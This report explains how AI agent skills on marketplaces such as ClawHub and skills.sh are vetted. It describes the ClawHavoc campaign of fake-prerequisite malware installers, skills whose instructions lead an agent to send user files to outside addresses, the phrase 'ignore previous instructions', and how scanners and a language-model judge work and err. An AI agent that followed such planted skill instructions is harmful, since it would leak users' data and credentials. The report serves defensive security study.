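# Vetting third-party agent skills and plugins: community review, automated audits and how reliable they are together

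## What agent skills are and how they can do harm

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks, such as reading and writing files, running commands on a computer and calling services over the internet. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and other files, that the agent loads to do one kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms or summarizing a spreadsheet. Anyone can write a skill, and authors publish them in public marketplaces such as ClawHub and skills.sh, where strangers install them. Vetting means screening skills for malicious behaviour with scanner programs, trial runs in isolation, user reports and inspection by trained reviewers. Skills need vetting because they work with whatever permissions the agent already has.

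### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the format in 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. It opens with a short block of metadata, which includes a name of at most 64 characters and a description, of at most 1,024 characters, of what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow as ordinary text in any form. The author may add scripts, reference documents, templates or any other files. The optional "allowed-tools" metadata field deserves a reviewer's attention because the skill's author uses it to list tools that are pre-approved to run. The field is experimental, and support for it varies between agents. The standard comes with a validation tool, but it checks only whether the metadata are well formed, not whether the skill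 is safe.

An agent loads a skill in stages, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) illustrates with a skill for PDF files. At start-up, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. When a user's request matches a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md into its context, the text the model uses to decide what to do next. If the instructions refer to another file, such as one on filling in forms, the agent opens it only when the task requires it. The agent can also run a script without reading it into its context.

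A reviewer who checks only SKILL.md misses the files that the agent will open later. The agent can also run a script without reading it, so the model's good judgement doesn't protect against what the script does.

Once an agent loads a skill's instructions, they sit in the same context as the user's request, and the agent acts on them. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes skill instructions that lead an agent to read documents, run bundled scripts or call other tools, all with the agent's own privileges. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, notes that a skill's logic is not isolated from the agent's authority. A malicious skill can therefore act through accounts the user is already logged in to, without its author having to find a software vulnerability.

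How much damage a malicious skill can do depends on the agent. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, runs on the user's own machine and can execute shell commands, change files and send network requests. VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus engines, writes in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that the damage can reach essentially the whole system unless the user confines the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment. People also connect such agents to their email, calendars and chat accounts. OpenClaw's developers say a malicious skill could send messages in the user's name, steal data or download more programs.

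### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

Vendors use "skill" and "plugin" in overlapping ways. In Anthropic's *Skills overview*, a skill is a procedure for a specific task, a plugin is a package of skills, connectors, commands and sub-agents, and the agent connects to external services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through this protocol, such as a tool that searches a company's customer database. In this report, "plugin" means any installable extension other than a single skill, including MCP servers, a broader definition than Anthropic's.

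Skills and MCP servers differ in what a reviewer has to inspect. A reviewer can read everything in a skill's folder, although the files may point to things outside it. With an MCP server, the reviewer also has to check which outside systems it can reach and what data can flow through it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) adds that servers describe their tools to the agent in natural language, which the agent may treat as instructions and the server's operator can change. The paper separates this tool layer from the skill's files and from the runtime layer, which is what the agent does when it executes the skill. A scanner that reads files can detect little of the runtime layer.

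### Bundled code and plain-language instructions

Skills can do harm through two channels, which Yang and colleagues call the code channel and the instruction channel. In the code channel, a skill's author puts a harmful script in the skill's folder and the agent runs it. This resembles the malware found in other software packages, which security companies have spent decades looking for.

The instruction channel has no close counterpart there. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a small skill that summarizes CSV files (plain-text tables). Suppose its instructions have the agent open the file, calculate statistics for each column, write a summary, and then send the file to an outside address "for validation". The user receives a correct summary, but the agent, which has the file open and a network connection available, has also sent a stranger a copy, including any salaries or patient records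 in it. The skill's folder need not contain any code, so an antivirus engine has nothing to match.

The example is hard to judge because skills often have ordinary reasons to send files to outside services. A skill for checking tax forms might upload them to a validation service that the user chose and pays for, and that step could have almost the same wording as the one in the example. To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to know what the skill is for, whether the step serves that purpose and whether the user would expect it.

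Of the 67,453 ClawHub skills in the snapshot that Koc and colleagues took on 31 May 2026, only about 10% included code files. The rest were plain text, but they can still do harm through what they lead the agent to do or persuade the user to do.

For vetting purposes, a malicious skill is one whose author built it to harm the person who installs it. Many more skills are carelessly made. When VirusTotal examined OpenClaw skills in early 2026, it separated those with intentional data theft or backdoors from a larger problem of sloppy work, such as passwords left in the code or more permissions than the task required. Researchers disagree about exactly how to separate malicious skills from carelessly made ones, and their choice greatly affects how many they count as malicious.

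### The ClawHavoc campaign

The best-documented attack of this kind took place on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. Mass uploading began on 31 January, when seven accounts put up 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account.

The name ClawHavoc comes from Koi, the security company that disclosed the campaign a day later. For Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), the researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. They counted 341 as malicious, and Yomtov validated each finding. Of the 341, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign.

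The malicious skills offered something attractive, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a tool to summarize YouTube videos, and their documentation looked professional. It included a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to first install a helper program, which was the malware. Windows users were told to download it, and Mac users were told to paste a command into the terminal. Koi found that 111 of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 posed as YouTube utilities, and 29 used ClawHub's name or a misspelling of it.

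The Mac program belonged to a family called Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects:

- passwords from the system keychain and data from the common browsers
- the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet
- Telegram sessions and chat logs
- files from the desktop and documents folders
- SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and the history of typed commands.

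The Windows program recorded keystrokes and could capture API keys and other credentials, including those the agent could reach.

Little of this was visible in the skills themselves. VirusTotal analyzed one that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool and found almost no code in the package. No antivirus engine flagged the package, but several flagged the program at the download link. "The malware is the workflow," VirusTotal's analysts concluded. Like the CSV example, ClawHavoc used written instructions, but it aimed them mostly at the user rather than the agent. That difference may not last, because an agent with terminal access can carry out an installation step itself.

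The six malicious skills outside the campaign were more varied. Three asked the user to install a fake authentication tool. The other three are clear cases of the code channel. Two of them had a working search function for a prediction market, with a backdoor that gave the attacker control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. The third posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, including the credentials in it, to an outside address.

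Later counts were higher. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700. Antiy CERT had counted at least 1,184 as of 5 February, but it included packages already removed from ClawHub, so the totals do not contradict each other. All these companies sell security products and have some interest in reporting a large number. Still, Koi published the names of all of its first 341, and VirusTotal separately attributed 314 malicious skills to the account at the top of Antiy's list. Two accounts were responsible for 1,067 of Antiy's 1,184 packages, or 90%.

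Nobody has published a reliable number of victims. Antiy CERT reports 14,285 downloads for a group of 60 malicious packages that were still online when it wrote, but a download led to an infection only if the user or the agent also followed the installation step.

The Hacker News reported that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could upload a skill to ClawHub at the time. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, responded by adding a button for reporting skills, and later that week the project announced automated scanning. But the problem continued. Unit 42 found that an account published two new ClawHub skills on 17 May 2026 with the same kind of false prerequisite, this time using a different server and a different data-stealing program.

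### When a skill can be checked

A skill passes through several points at which someone can inspect it, and the people in a position to act change along the way.

1. At submission, the marketplace can examine a package before anyone else sees it. ClawHub now has such a gate, in which several scanners feed an automated review.
2. At listing, the marketplace decides whether to show the skill, attach a warning or block the download. It can also publish the scan results, so that users can weigh them.
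3. At installation, the user or the user's employer can check. Koi released a tool that compares a skill with a list of known malicious ones, and Anthropic advises people to read the bundled files of any skill from a less trusted source, with particular attention to instructions that connect to outside addresses. For a skill that arrives by email or from a private repository, there may be no earlier check than this one.
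4. At update, the question opens again, since approval of one version covers nothing that the author adds in the next. OpenClaw announced daily re-scans of all active skills for a related reason, namely that a skill once judged clean may turn out to be malicious.
5. After a report from a user, moderators can look again. ClawHub can place a listing or a publisher under a moderation hold for severe findings. By then some people have probably installed the skill, so this check limits the damage more than it prevents it.

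### Five measures of a check

All of these checks miss some malicious skills and flag some harmless ones. A flag marks a skill as needing attention, whether or not it blocks installation. Four counts are enough to describe both kinds of mistake. In a hypothetical marketplace of 1,000 skills, 50 are malicious and a scanner flags 135.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 40 | 10 | 50 |
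| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The five measures follow by division:

- Recall is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags: 40/50, or 80%. Other names for it are sensitivity and detection rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags: 95/950, or 10%.
- Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, here 855/950, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious: 40/135, or about 30%.
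- Prevalence is the share of all skills that are malicious: 50/1,000, or 5%.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that get flagged, but people often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong. In this example the false-positive rate is 10%, yet 95 of the 135 flags, or 70%, fall on harmless skills. Overall accuracy is also misleading, since a scanner that never flagged anything would be right about 95% of the skills in this marketplace. Of the 865 unflagged skills, 10 are malicious, so a clean result lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 5% to 1.2% but doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

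Recall and the false-positive rate describe the scanner, at least as long as the kinds of skill it meets stay the same. Precision depends on the marketplace as well. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In Koi's first audit, 341 of 2,857 skills (12%) were malicious. At that prevalence, the hypothetical scanner would have a precision of 52%, so about half of the skills it flagged would be malicious. Koc and colleagues report a malicious verdict for 206 of their 67,453 skills, or 0.3%. They warn against reading this as an estimate of prevalence because the verdicts are automated. If the true prevalence were that low, though, the same scanner would have a precision of about 2%, and reviewers would have to go through more than 40 flagged skills to find one malicious one.

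Much of the gap between 12% and 0.3% may come from one campaign. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's audit would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Bulk uploads also distort recall. A rule that recognized only the ClawHavoc template could reach 98% recall on Koi's list while missing the other six malicious skills.

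## How the main marketplaces check what they list

Three of the five skill marketplaces that Yang and colleagues surveyed run automated scanners on the skills they list: ClawHub, skills.sh and skillmd.com. The researchers found no scanner at skillsmp.com or skills.rest. ClawHub's procedure is the easiest to examine because OpenClaw, the project behind it, has published its rules, its scanning software and a dataset of its verdicts. OpenClaw changed the procedure several times during 2026, so a description written in May is out of date.

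### Who may publish on ClawHub

ClawHub is still open to the public. According to the July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Publishing*, before any scan ClawHub confirms that the uploader has the right to publish under the chosen owner name, which may belong to an individual or an organization. It then validates the metadata, version, files and source information, and publishes nothing if validation fails. These checks tie a release to an account, but an attacker can easily pass them with their own account.

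ClawHub's rules for plugins are stricter. If a plugin's name begins with an owner's name, ClawHub rejects the upload unless it is published under that owner. Only someone with access to the @openclaw account can publish a package under @openclaw, which stops a stranger from posing as that organization. The publisher also has to identify the source code repository and the exact version of the code.

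OpenClaw keeps new plugin releases off the public install pages until automated checks finish, but it says only that new skill releases "may" be kept off until review finishes. In February, it published a skill before scanning it, so people may have been able to install it unchecked. When it later announced a collaboration with the chip maker NVIDIA, OpenClaw said that every skill passes a verification gate before publication. That doesn't quite agree with its statement that skills "may" be held, so a user who wants to be sure can look for a finished audit on the skill's page.

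### From scan to verdict

ClawHub's first automated check, introduced in February 2026, relied on VirusTotal alone. As OpenClaw described it, ClawHub packed each skill into an archive and looked up the archive's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had no analysis on file, ClawHub uploaded the archive, and a language model at VirusTotal summarized what the skill did. ClawHub approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones.

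By the end of May, ClawHub was using a longer pipeline called ClawScan. Koc and colleagues describe four steps, of which the last was only a proposal:

1. Scan. Three scanners examine the skill. A static analysis program looks for dangerous patterns in the text and code, VirusTotal looks for known malware, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for risks in the skill's instructions and in the powers it requests.
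2. Evaluate. A language-model agent reads the scanners' results together with the skill's origin, its metadata and its moderation history. It then returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.
3. Skill card. ClawHub attaches a document that identifies the publisher and describes what the skill can do, where it came from and what ClawScan found. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub verifies these details and does not take them from the publisher's own description.
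4. Sign. A digital signature would let the user's computer confirm that the files it received are the ones ClawHub had examined.

In the second step, an agent that OpenClaw calls the judge decides the verdict. It runs on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the model GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts in the May dataset. The judge treats the scanners' results as evidence and can overrule them in either direction. It rated one skill with 173 SkillSpector findings suspicious rather than malicious. Another skill, which copies a user's meeting notes to local files, got SkillSpector's top risk score of 100. The judge still rated it clean because its documentation describes how it uses the user's logged-in session. Conversely, 50 of the 206 malicious verdicts went to skills that none of the three scanners had flagged. Koc and colleagues attribute these verdicts to origin, metadata and moderation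 context.

OpenClaw has good reason not to let SkillSpector block skills on its own. Yang and colleagues collected audit results for about 84,600 ClawHub skills and found that SkillSpector recommended against installing up to 45.8% of them. Blocking all of these could remove nearly half the catalogue, and most of the blocked skills would presumably be harmless.

But the arrangement relies heavily on one model's judgement. The model rated its confidence as high for 87.1% of its verdicts, but that is no evidence that they were right. Koc and colleagues say that people have verified some of the malicious skills in the dataset, but the team hasn't released those labels, so outsiders can't use them to calculate the model's error rate. They also acknowledge that a different model could draw the line between clean and suspicious skills in a different place.

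The judge also works entirely from the skill's files and the information around them. According to an audit page on ClawHub, ClawScan does not execute the skill, so this pipeline has no sandbox run and can miss behaviour that appears only when an agent uses the skill.

### Which scanners ClawHub runs

In May, ClawHub ran static analysis, VirusTotal and SkillSpector. By September it had added A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard), a scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab that uses a language-model agent to inspect the skill. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* still listed VirusTotal in September, but the late-November version does not.

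| Scanner | May 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Yes | Yes, as internal evidence | Yes, but named only in technical notes |
| VirusTotal | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| SkillSpector | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A.I.G | No | Yes, for skills only | Yes, for skills only |

The November technical notes also mention a scanner called Endor, whose result may be absent. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), released in July, includes a configuration that is supposed to match what ClawHub runs in production. That configuration contains SkillSpector, the static rules and the GPT-5.5 judge, but not VirusTotal. Since VirusTotal was still on the audit page two months later, ClawHub may have been running it separately, and might still be doing so without showing it publicly. However, Yang and colleagues don't list VirusTotal among ClawHub's scanners either.

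If ClawHub has really stopped using VirusTotal, that is a large change. In the May dataset, VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, and SkillSpector flagged 14. Some of the 150 might have received the same verdict without VirusTotal, and A.I.G may detect others. On its audit page, OpenClaw gives no reason for the removal and no performance figures for the new combination. The May results may therefore not hold for ClawHub's current verdicts.

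A.I.G supplies evidence to the judge and cannot block a skill by itself. Before A.I.G runs, however, ClawHub always rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, because the current version of A.I.G cannot inspect them. OpenClaw is keeping this rule until Tencent ships a fix.

### What a ClawHub user sees and what a flag does

Each skill or plugin has an audit page with one of six statuses. Pass means ClawHub found no visible issue above low risk. Review means the user should read the findings before installing, and Warn indicates a high-impact concern. Malicious means "Do not install." Pending means the audit has not finished, and Error means it could not be completed.

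A risk level of low, medium or high appears next to the status and describes how much power the skill would have if used as intended. In OpenClaw's example, a skill for publishing content may have the status Review and a medium risk level simply because it can act through the user's account. The judge's main test is coherence, meaning whether the skill's name, description, requested permissions and actual content fit what a user would reasonably expect, so a skill that needs a password for an obvious purpose can pass.

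The scanners may also have found something in a skill that gets a Pass. ClawHub leaves low-confidence findings out of the public summary to keep it readable, but the omitted findings could include a weak sign of a real attack.

Different parts of an audit can reach very different results. The audit page for one skill, which lets an agent operate OpenClaw through typed commands, lists it as clean according to all 66 antivirus vendors on VirusTotal. But ClawScan reported a high-severity finding because an agent could use the skill to change OpenClaw's settings, including the policy on which actions need approval, without first turning on the skill's "risky mode".

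ClawHub blocks installation only for versions it judges malicious, its most severe verdict. A skill with a lesser flag can stay on the site with a warning. For example, ClawHub has kept a page online with the banner "Skill flagged — review recommended" for a security tool that checks whether installed skills have changed.

How useful such warnings are depends on how many there are. In May, 37.8% of the skills were judged suspicious and 0.3% malicious. Koc and colleagues present "suspicious" as advice to review a skill before trusting it. One skill in that group, from a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls Roku television devices. The judge flagged it because its description didn't properly disclose some ways of sending it commands. That warning was fair, but users who see warnings on more than a third of the catalogue will probably learn to click past them.

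Audits also fail for technical reasons. OpenClaw's November notes describe tests on skills whose scans had gone wrong in production, including a scan that timed out on a SKILL.md smaller than 8 kilobytes. A skill marked Error or Pending is best treated as unchecked.

### Where people take part on ClawHub

People get involved mainly after the automated verdict. Signed-in users can report a listing, and OpenClaw says it may combine automated checks, statistical signs of abuse, user reports and staff review when deciding what to act on. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, a moderation hold may hide existing content and keep new releases hidden until ClawHub has reviewed the problem. A policy violation can also lead to a hold, and ClawHub can lift a hold if the finding was a false positive.

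ClawHub checks every day for signs that a publisher is abusing the marketplace. It can automatically warn a publisher who reaches the threshold for a possible ban, and it may apply the penalty without a human decision if the publisher is still over the threshold at the next eligible check after the warning's deadline. OpenClaw excludes less certain signals from this process, and people who have lost access can appeal through a form.

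When ClawHub blocks a release as malicious, the publisher can download the scan results, correct the problem and upload a new version. This is fair to honest publishers, who would otherwise have to guess what went wrong. It also gives dishonest publishers some feedback, so a marketplace that offers it needs to watch for repeated attempts from the same account.

Outside researchers who find a live malicious skill that ClawHub missed can report the details privately and propose a new scanner configuration in public. The maintainers test accepted proposals on part of SkillTrustBench, a public set of labelled skills, and store the dated results as a baseline for the next proposal. Comparing results with the baseline guards against changes that catch one new attack but make the scanner worse overall.

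These rules don't require a person to read a skill before ClawHub lists it. Such a requirement would be hard to impose, since OpenClaw counts thousands of publishing events a day.

### Three outside audits at skills.sh

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, launched skills.sh in January 2026. The site carries audits by the security companies Gen Digital, Socket and Snyk. All three run their scanners as remote services, so Yang and colleagues could not study how the scanners work or include them in their tests.

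According to Snyk's *Securing the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Vercel's servers send a new skill to Snyk for analysis when someone installs it with the site's command-line tool. Snyk's scanner combines fixed rules with several language-model judges and covers eight categories of risk. The skill's page then shows the result through a "Security Verified" badge. Snyk calls this submission-time scanning, although an installation triggers it. The company also re-evaluates skills as its detection improves.

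Snyk is less clear about what happens to a skill that fails. It argues that its detectors are accurate enough to block malicious skills automatically, but it doesn't report that Vercel uses them this way. The announcement gives two examples of flagged skills. Find-skills, which had more than 235,000 weekly installs, received a medium-risk finding because it exposes the agent to third-party content. Snyk rated browser-use a critical risk for problems including insecure credential handling and suspicious download addresses. These findings concern risky design at least as much as malice, so blocking skills because of them would remove tools that many people want.

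Snyk reports that its critical-level detectors catch 90–100% of confirmed malicious skills and raise no false alarms on the 100 most popular legitimate skills on skills.sh. The announcement doesn't include the number of malicious skills behind the first figure. Zero false alarms in a random sample of 100 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and this sample was not random. Popular skills are likely to be better made and better documented than the rest. Snyk also sells security products, so these figures need an independent test before anyone bases a blocking rule on them.

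Snyk describes no role for human reviewers. It says manual review doesn't scale and that community reporting is too slow for a catalogue that was then growing by 147 skills a day.

### skillmd.com and the marketplaces without scanners

According to Yang and colleagues, skillmd.com runs three scanners: SkillSpector, Cisco's skill-scanner and its own SkillMD Review. SkillMD Review reports four flags about what a skill can do, with no severity levels and no rule for when to block it. The flags can help a user see whether a skill does more than its task requires, but the other two scanners or the user must judge whether it is malicious.

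skillsmp.com is far larger than ClawHub, with more than four million skill files in its index according to Yang and colleagues. A person who installs a skill from there or from skills.rest has to do the checking. The lack of scanners on such sites also limits what any single marketplace can achieve, because the skill format is an open standard and an author whose skill ClawHub has blocked can offer the same files elsewhere.

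Yang and colleagues did not survey Anthropic's plugin directory, OpenAI's app directory or the official MCP registry. A company whose staff install from those catalogues has to read each operator's review rules itself and shouldn't take a listing as proof that anyone has scanned the plugin.

### The procedures compared

The independent error rates in the table come from Yang and colleagues, who tested scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The ranges come from using three different language models. Each rate is for one scanner working alone, at a blocking threshold that the researchers either chose or took from the scanner's own recommendation. The rates don't measure how often a marketplace makes errors, and on ClawHub the judge may reach a different verdict from any of the scanners.

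| Marketplace | Automated checks | Human involvement | Effect of a flag | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | SkillSpector, A.I.G (skills only) and static rules, followed by a language-model judge | User reports, staff review of holds, appeals | Malicious verdict blocks; lesser flags warn; moderation holds can hide a listing | SkillSpector: recall 69–94%, false positives 7–22%. A.I.G: 80–88% and 7–14%. Static rules: 7% and 0%. Koc and colleagues give none for the judge's verdict |
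| skills.sh | Audits by Gen Digital, Socket and Snyk | None described by Snyk | Result shown on the skill's page; Snyk does not report automatic blocking | Snyk's own claim: recall 90–100%, no false positives on 100 popular skills. Yang and colleagues could not test the three audits |
| skillmd.com | SkillSpector, Cisco's skill-scanner, SkillMD Review | None described by Yang and colleagues | Not described by Yang and colleagues | SkillSpector: as above. skill-scanner with a language model: recall 88–95%, false positives 17–18% |
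| skillsmp.com, skills.rest | None found | None described by Yang and colleagues | No scanner to raise one | Not applicable |

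## Deciding what counts as malicious and building a test set

The error rates in that comparison depend on which skills Yang and colleagues counted as malicious. One of their datasets contained 157 skills from real marketplaces, and the researchers who collected them had labelled them all malicious. Yang and colleagues reviewed the skills again and judged only 95 to be malicious.

A scanner that flagged exactly those 95 would have a recall of 61% by the original labels and 100% by the revised ones. A scanner that flagged all 157 would have perfect recall either way, but by the revised labels it would also raise false alarms on 34 harmless skills. A detection rate therefore means little until its publisher explains what counts as malicious and how they labelled the skills in the reference set, the collection they tested the scanner against.

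### Classifying skills by intent and harm

Yang and colleagues consider whether the author designed a skill to compromise its user, and whether its behaviour can cause damage. The answers give four categories:

| Intent | Behaviour can cause damage | No harmful behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Uncertain | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Legitimate | Risky | Benign |

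A skill built with malicious intent counts as malicious even if it does no damage. For example, a password stealer is still malicious after its server goes offline. Harm matters only when the intent is legitimate, where it separates risky skills from benign ones.

The skill Evilweather answers weather queries, but it also adds an SSH key to the computer's list of approved keys, which lets the key's owner log in as administrator. A weather skill has no use for this, so Evilweather counts as malicious.

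Whoop-central connects an agent to the user's health data, handling both biometric data and the tokens that open the user's account. Koc and colleagues report that SkillSpector gave it the top risk score of 100. But a health-data skill needs access to both, and nothing in their description points to harmful behaviour. It is benign, although a leak of the tokens would be serious.

The third skill, agent-tinman, is harder to classify. VirusTotal detected something in it, and it contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions", a common sign of prompt injection (text written to make an agent disregard its user's wishes). But a skill for testing an agent's defences could contain the same phrase. ClawHub left agent-tinman marked as suspicious until a person could review it.

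A definition of malicious intent can be clear and still not specify who the victim must be. ClawHub gave a malicious verdict to browse, a skill for automating a web browser, because it promotes ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. The skill does what its installer wants, and any victims are the websites. Koc and colleagues compare it to the "potentially unwanted applications" that antivirus companies list separately from malware. A marketplace can reasonably refuse such a skill, but it isn't malicious if "malicious" means built to harm the installer. Letting browse through therefore counts as a scanner error under ClawHub's verdict but not under Yang and colleagues' definition.

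### What happened when researchers checked the labels

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the 157 skills by filtering 98,380 skills they had downloaded from skills.rest and skillsmp.com in January 2026. They searched for 14 suspicious patterns, using fixed rules for code and adding a language model for instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran every candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials as bait, and 762 triggered at least one warning sign. Two of the researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

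A skill counted as malicious only if it showed at least one of six kinds of behaviour and its implementation pointed to intentional abuse. One of the six is "hidden functionality", meaning capabilities that a user couldn't infer from the description. A poorly documented skill can look much the same, which may be one reason Yang and colleagues confirmed fewer skills.

Liu and colleagues report 99.6% precision for their verification. The marketplaces' removal of all 157 skills, which they also treat as independent confirmation, is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues themselves say that neither marketplace vetted its listings, and an operator told that a skill is malicious has little reason to keep it online. Yang and colleagues' review is also a judgement, and another team might draw the line elsewhere. Still, the gap between 99.6% and 61% is too large to treat the original labels as settled.

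*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) included 703 skills labelled malicious from public marketplaces and sharing sites. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, which left 193, and confirmed that 148 of those were malicious, a somewhat higher share than in the first dataset. Across both datasets, they confirmed 243 of 350 skills (69%), judged 53 harmless (15%) and rated the other 54 risky or suspicious.

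*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 public datasets and found 34 cases in which the same skill was labelled malicious in one place and benign in another. That is few among thousands of skills, but the comparison can reveal a contradiction only where datasets overlap. In 31 of the 34 cases, Wang and colleagues would not have relied on the benign label anyway.

Artificial test cases also contain errors. While studying why scanners missed certain skills, Yang and colleagues found six that were labelled malicious but had no identifiable harmful content. Four contained only invisible characters, and two had no malicious content in the files supplied. The researchers found these because at least one scanner had not flagged them, so they would have missed any mislabelled skill that every scanner flagged.

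### What each kind of label can support

Researchers can label a skill malicious because they built the attack themselves, they saw harmful behaviour when they ran it, a person judged it malicious, or a scanner flagged it. Many datasets combine these kinds of evidence.

Constructed attacks are useful for measuring recall on particular kinds of attack, including kinds that rarely turn up in marketplaces. Guo and colleagues took patterns from known malicious software packages and collections of prompt injections and inserted them into harmless skills, planning for 108 combinations of attack channel, harmful behaviour and placement. A coding agent then loaded each skill in a sandbox, and the team kept the skill only if the intended behaviour occurred. In this check, 94.5% of the code attacks passed but only 75.8% of the prompt injections did, leaving 3,214 working attacks. Constructed attacks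 can't show how common such attacks are, and real attackers may write theirs differently.

Skills from real marketplaces avoid that problem, but they can be very repetitive. Of Guo and colleagues' 703 skills, 86.3% used a fake prerequisite like those in ClawHavoc, and 81% came from two accounts. In Liu and colleagues' study, one actor imitating well-known brands produced 54.1% of the confirmed malicious skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyande, 2026) describes a more varied group of 82 skills that hid an attack behind a harmless cover story, of which 41% were malicious installers. The mix of skills in a test set can strongly affect a scanner's measured recall. VirusTotal's changed by 66 percentage points depending on which part of Guo and colleagues' dataset was used.

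Running a skill gives good evidence of what it did but not of why. Liu and colleagues' reviewers confirmed only 157 of the 762 skills that had triggered a warning sign, or 21%, so labelling skills as malicious from warning signs alone would have been wrong about four times out of five by their standard. A run without warning signs doesn't establish that a skill is harmless either. They stopped each container after 60 seconds, and some behaviour may take longer to appear or need a different request.

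Of these methods, only human judgement deals directly with intent. For *MalSkills* (2026), two researchers independently examined 620 skills flagged by a new scanner, and a third, more experienced researcher settled their disagreements. They confirmed 400 as malicious, giving the scanner an estimated precision of 65%. Its recall can't be estimated from these labels because the review covered only flagged skills.

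A scanner's own verdict is the weakest basis for a reference set. If ClawHub's verdicts served as the correct answers, ClawScan would score 100% by definition, and scanners that work in a similar way would probably look better than they are. Koc and colleagues therefore call the verdicts in their dataset a "silver standard" and use the dataset to study how often scanners disagree. When Wang and colleagues merged their datasets, they recorded even ClawHub's "malicious" verdicts as "uncertain".

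### Merging 13 datasets into MaliciousSkillBench

Wang and colleagues' MaliciousSkillBench is the broadest attempt so far to combine these datasets. It draws on 13 sources, including the similarly named MalSkillBench. The sources contained 182,699 records, about 93% of which had only scanner output as evidence.

Wang and colleagues accepted a malicious record only if they had the skill's text, evidence of malice beyond a scanner verdict, and a fixed version of the source to trace it to. Under these rules, they took nothing from the ClawHub dataset or from Skill-Inject, which contains attacks paired with tasks rather than finished malicious skills. Two more sources had published labels without the files, so the team obtained 236 skills from the original researchers' archives.

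For the harmless side, they started with 48,217 candidates and set aside 45,966, mostly because the evidence was too weak. A skill that no scanner had flagged, for instance, didn't qualify as benign. They then removed copies and contradictory labels:

| Stage | Malicious | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Records that met the rules | 8,414 | 2,251 |
| Without exact copies | 7,562 | 2,238 |
| Without copies that differ only in formatting | 7,539 | 2,238 |
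| Without skills that have opposite labels | 7,505 | 2,235 |

The remaining skills can still resemble each other closely, since an attacker or a benchmark author may reuse one template and change only the names and addresses. Wang and colleagues grouped the malicious skills by similarity and found 4,588 families, the largest with 146 members. They kept these skills in the dataset, but for one test they divided the skills into training and test data without splitting any family. Otherwise a detector could do well by matching templates from its training data.

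More than 80% of the malicious skills in the merged dataset come from MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench, and most are constructed. Malicious skills also make up 77% of the total, so a scanner's precision on this dataset would be almost useless to a marketplace operator.

Merging didn't settle the disputed labels either. Wang and colleagues included all 157 of Liu and colleagues' skills as malicious, even those that Yang and colleagues didn't confirm. They also appear to list all of MalSkillBench under "human review and runtime evidence", although Guo and colleagues say they checked the attacks they generated with a sandbox run and a language-model judge.

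### How common malicious skills are

Published estimates of prevalence range from well under 1% to more than a third of all skills, largely because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Malicious behaviour in a trial run, confirmed by two reviewers | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | Flagged skills that reviewers confirmed | 400 of about 150,000 (0.27%) |
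| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub's automated malicious verdicts | 206 of 67,453 (0.31%) |
| Earlier scan of 31,132 skills | Severe patterns that suggest malicious intent | 5.2% |
| Koi (vendor) | Skills judged malicious during the ClawHavoc campaign | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
| Snyk (2026) (vendor) | At least one critical security issue | 534 of 3,984 (13.4%) |
| Snyk (vendor) | At least one security issue of any severity | 1,467 of 3,984 (36.8%) |

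The size of the *MalSkills* collection is an inference from its name, Wild-Skills-150K.

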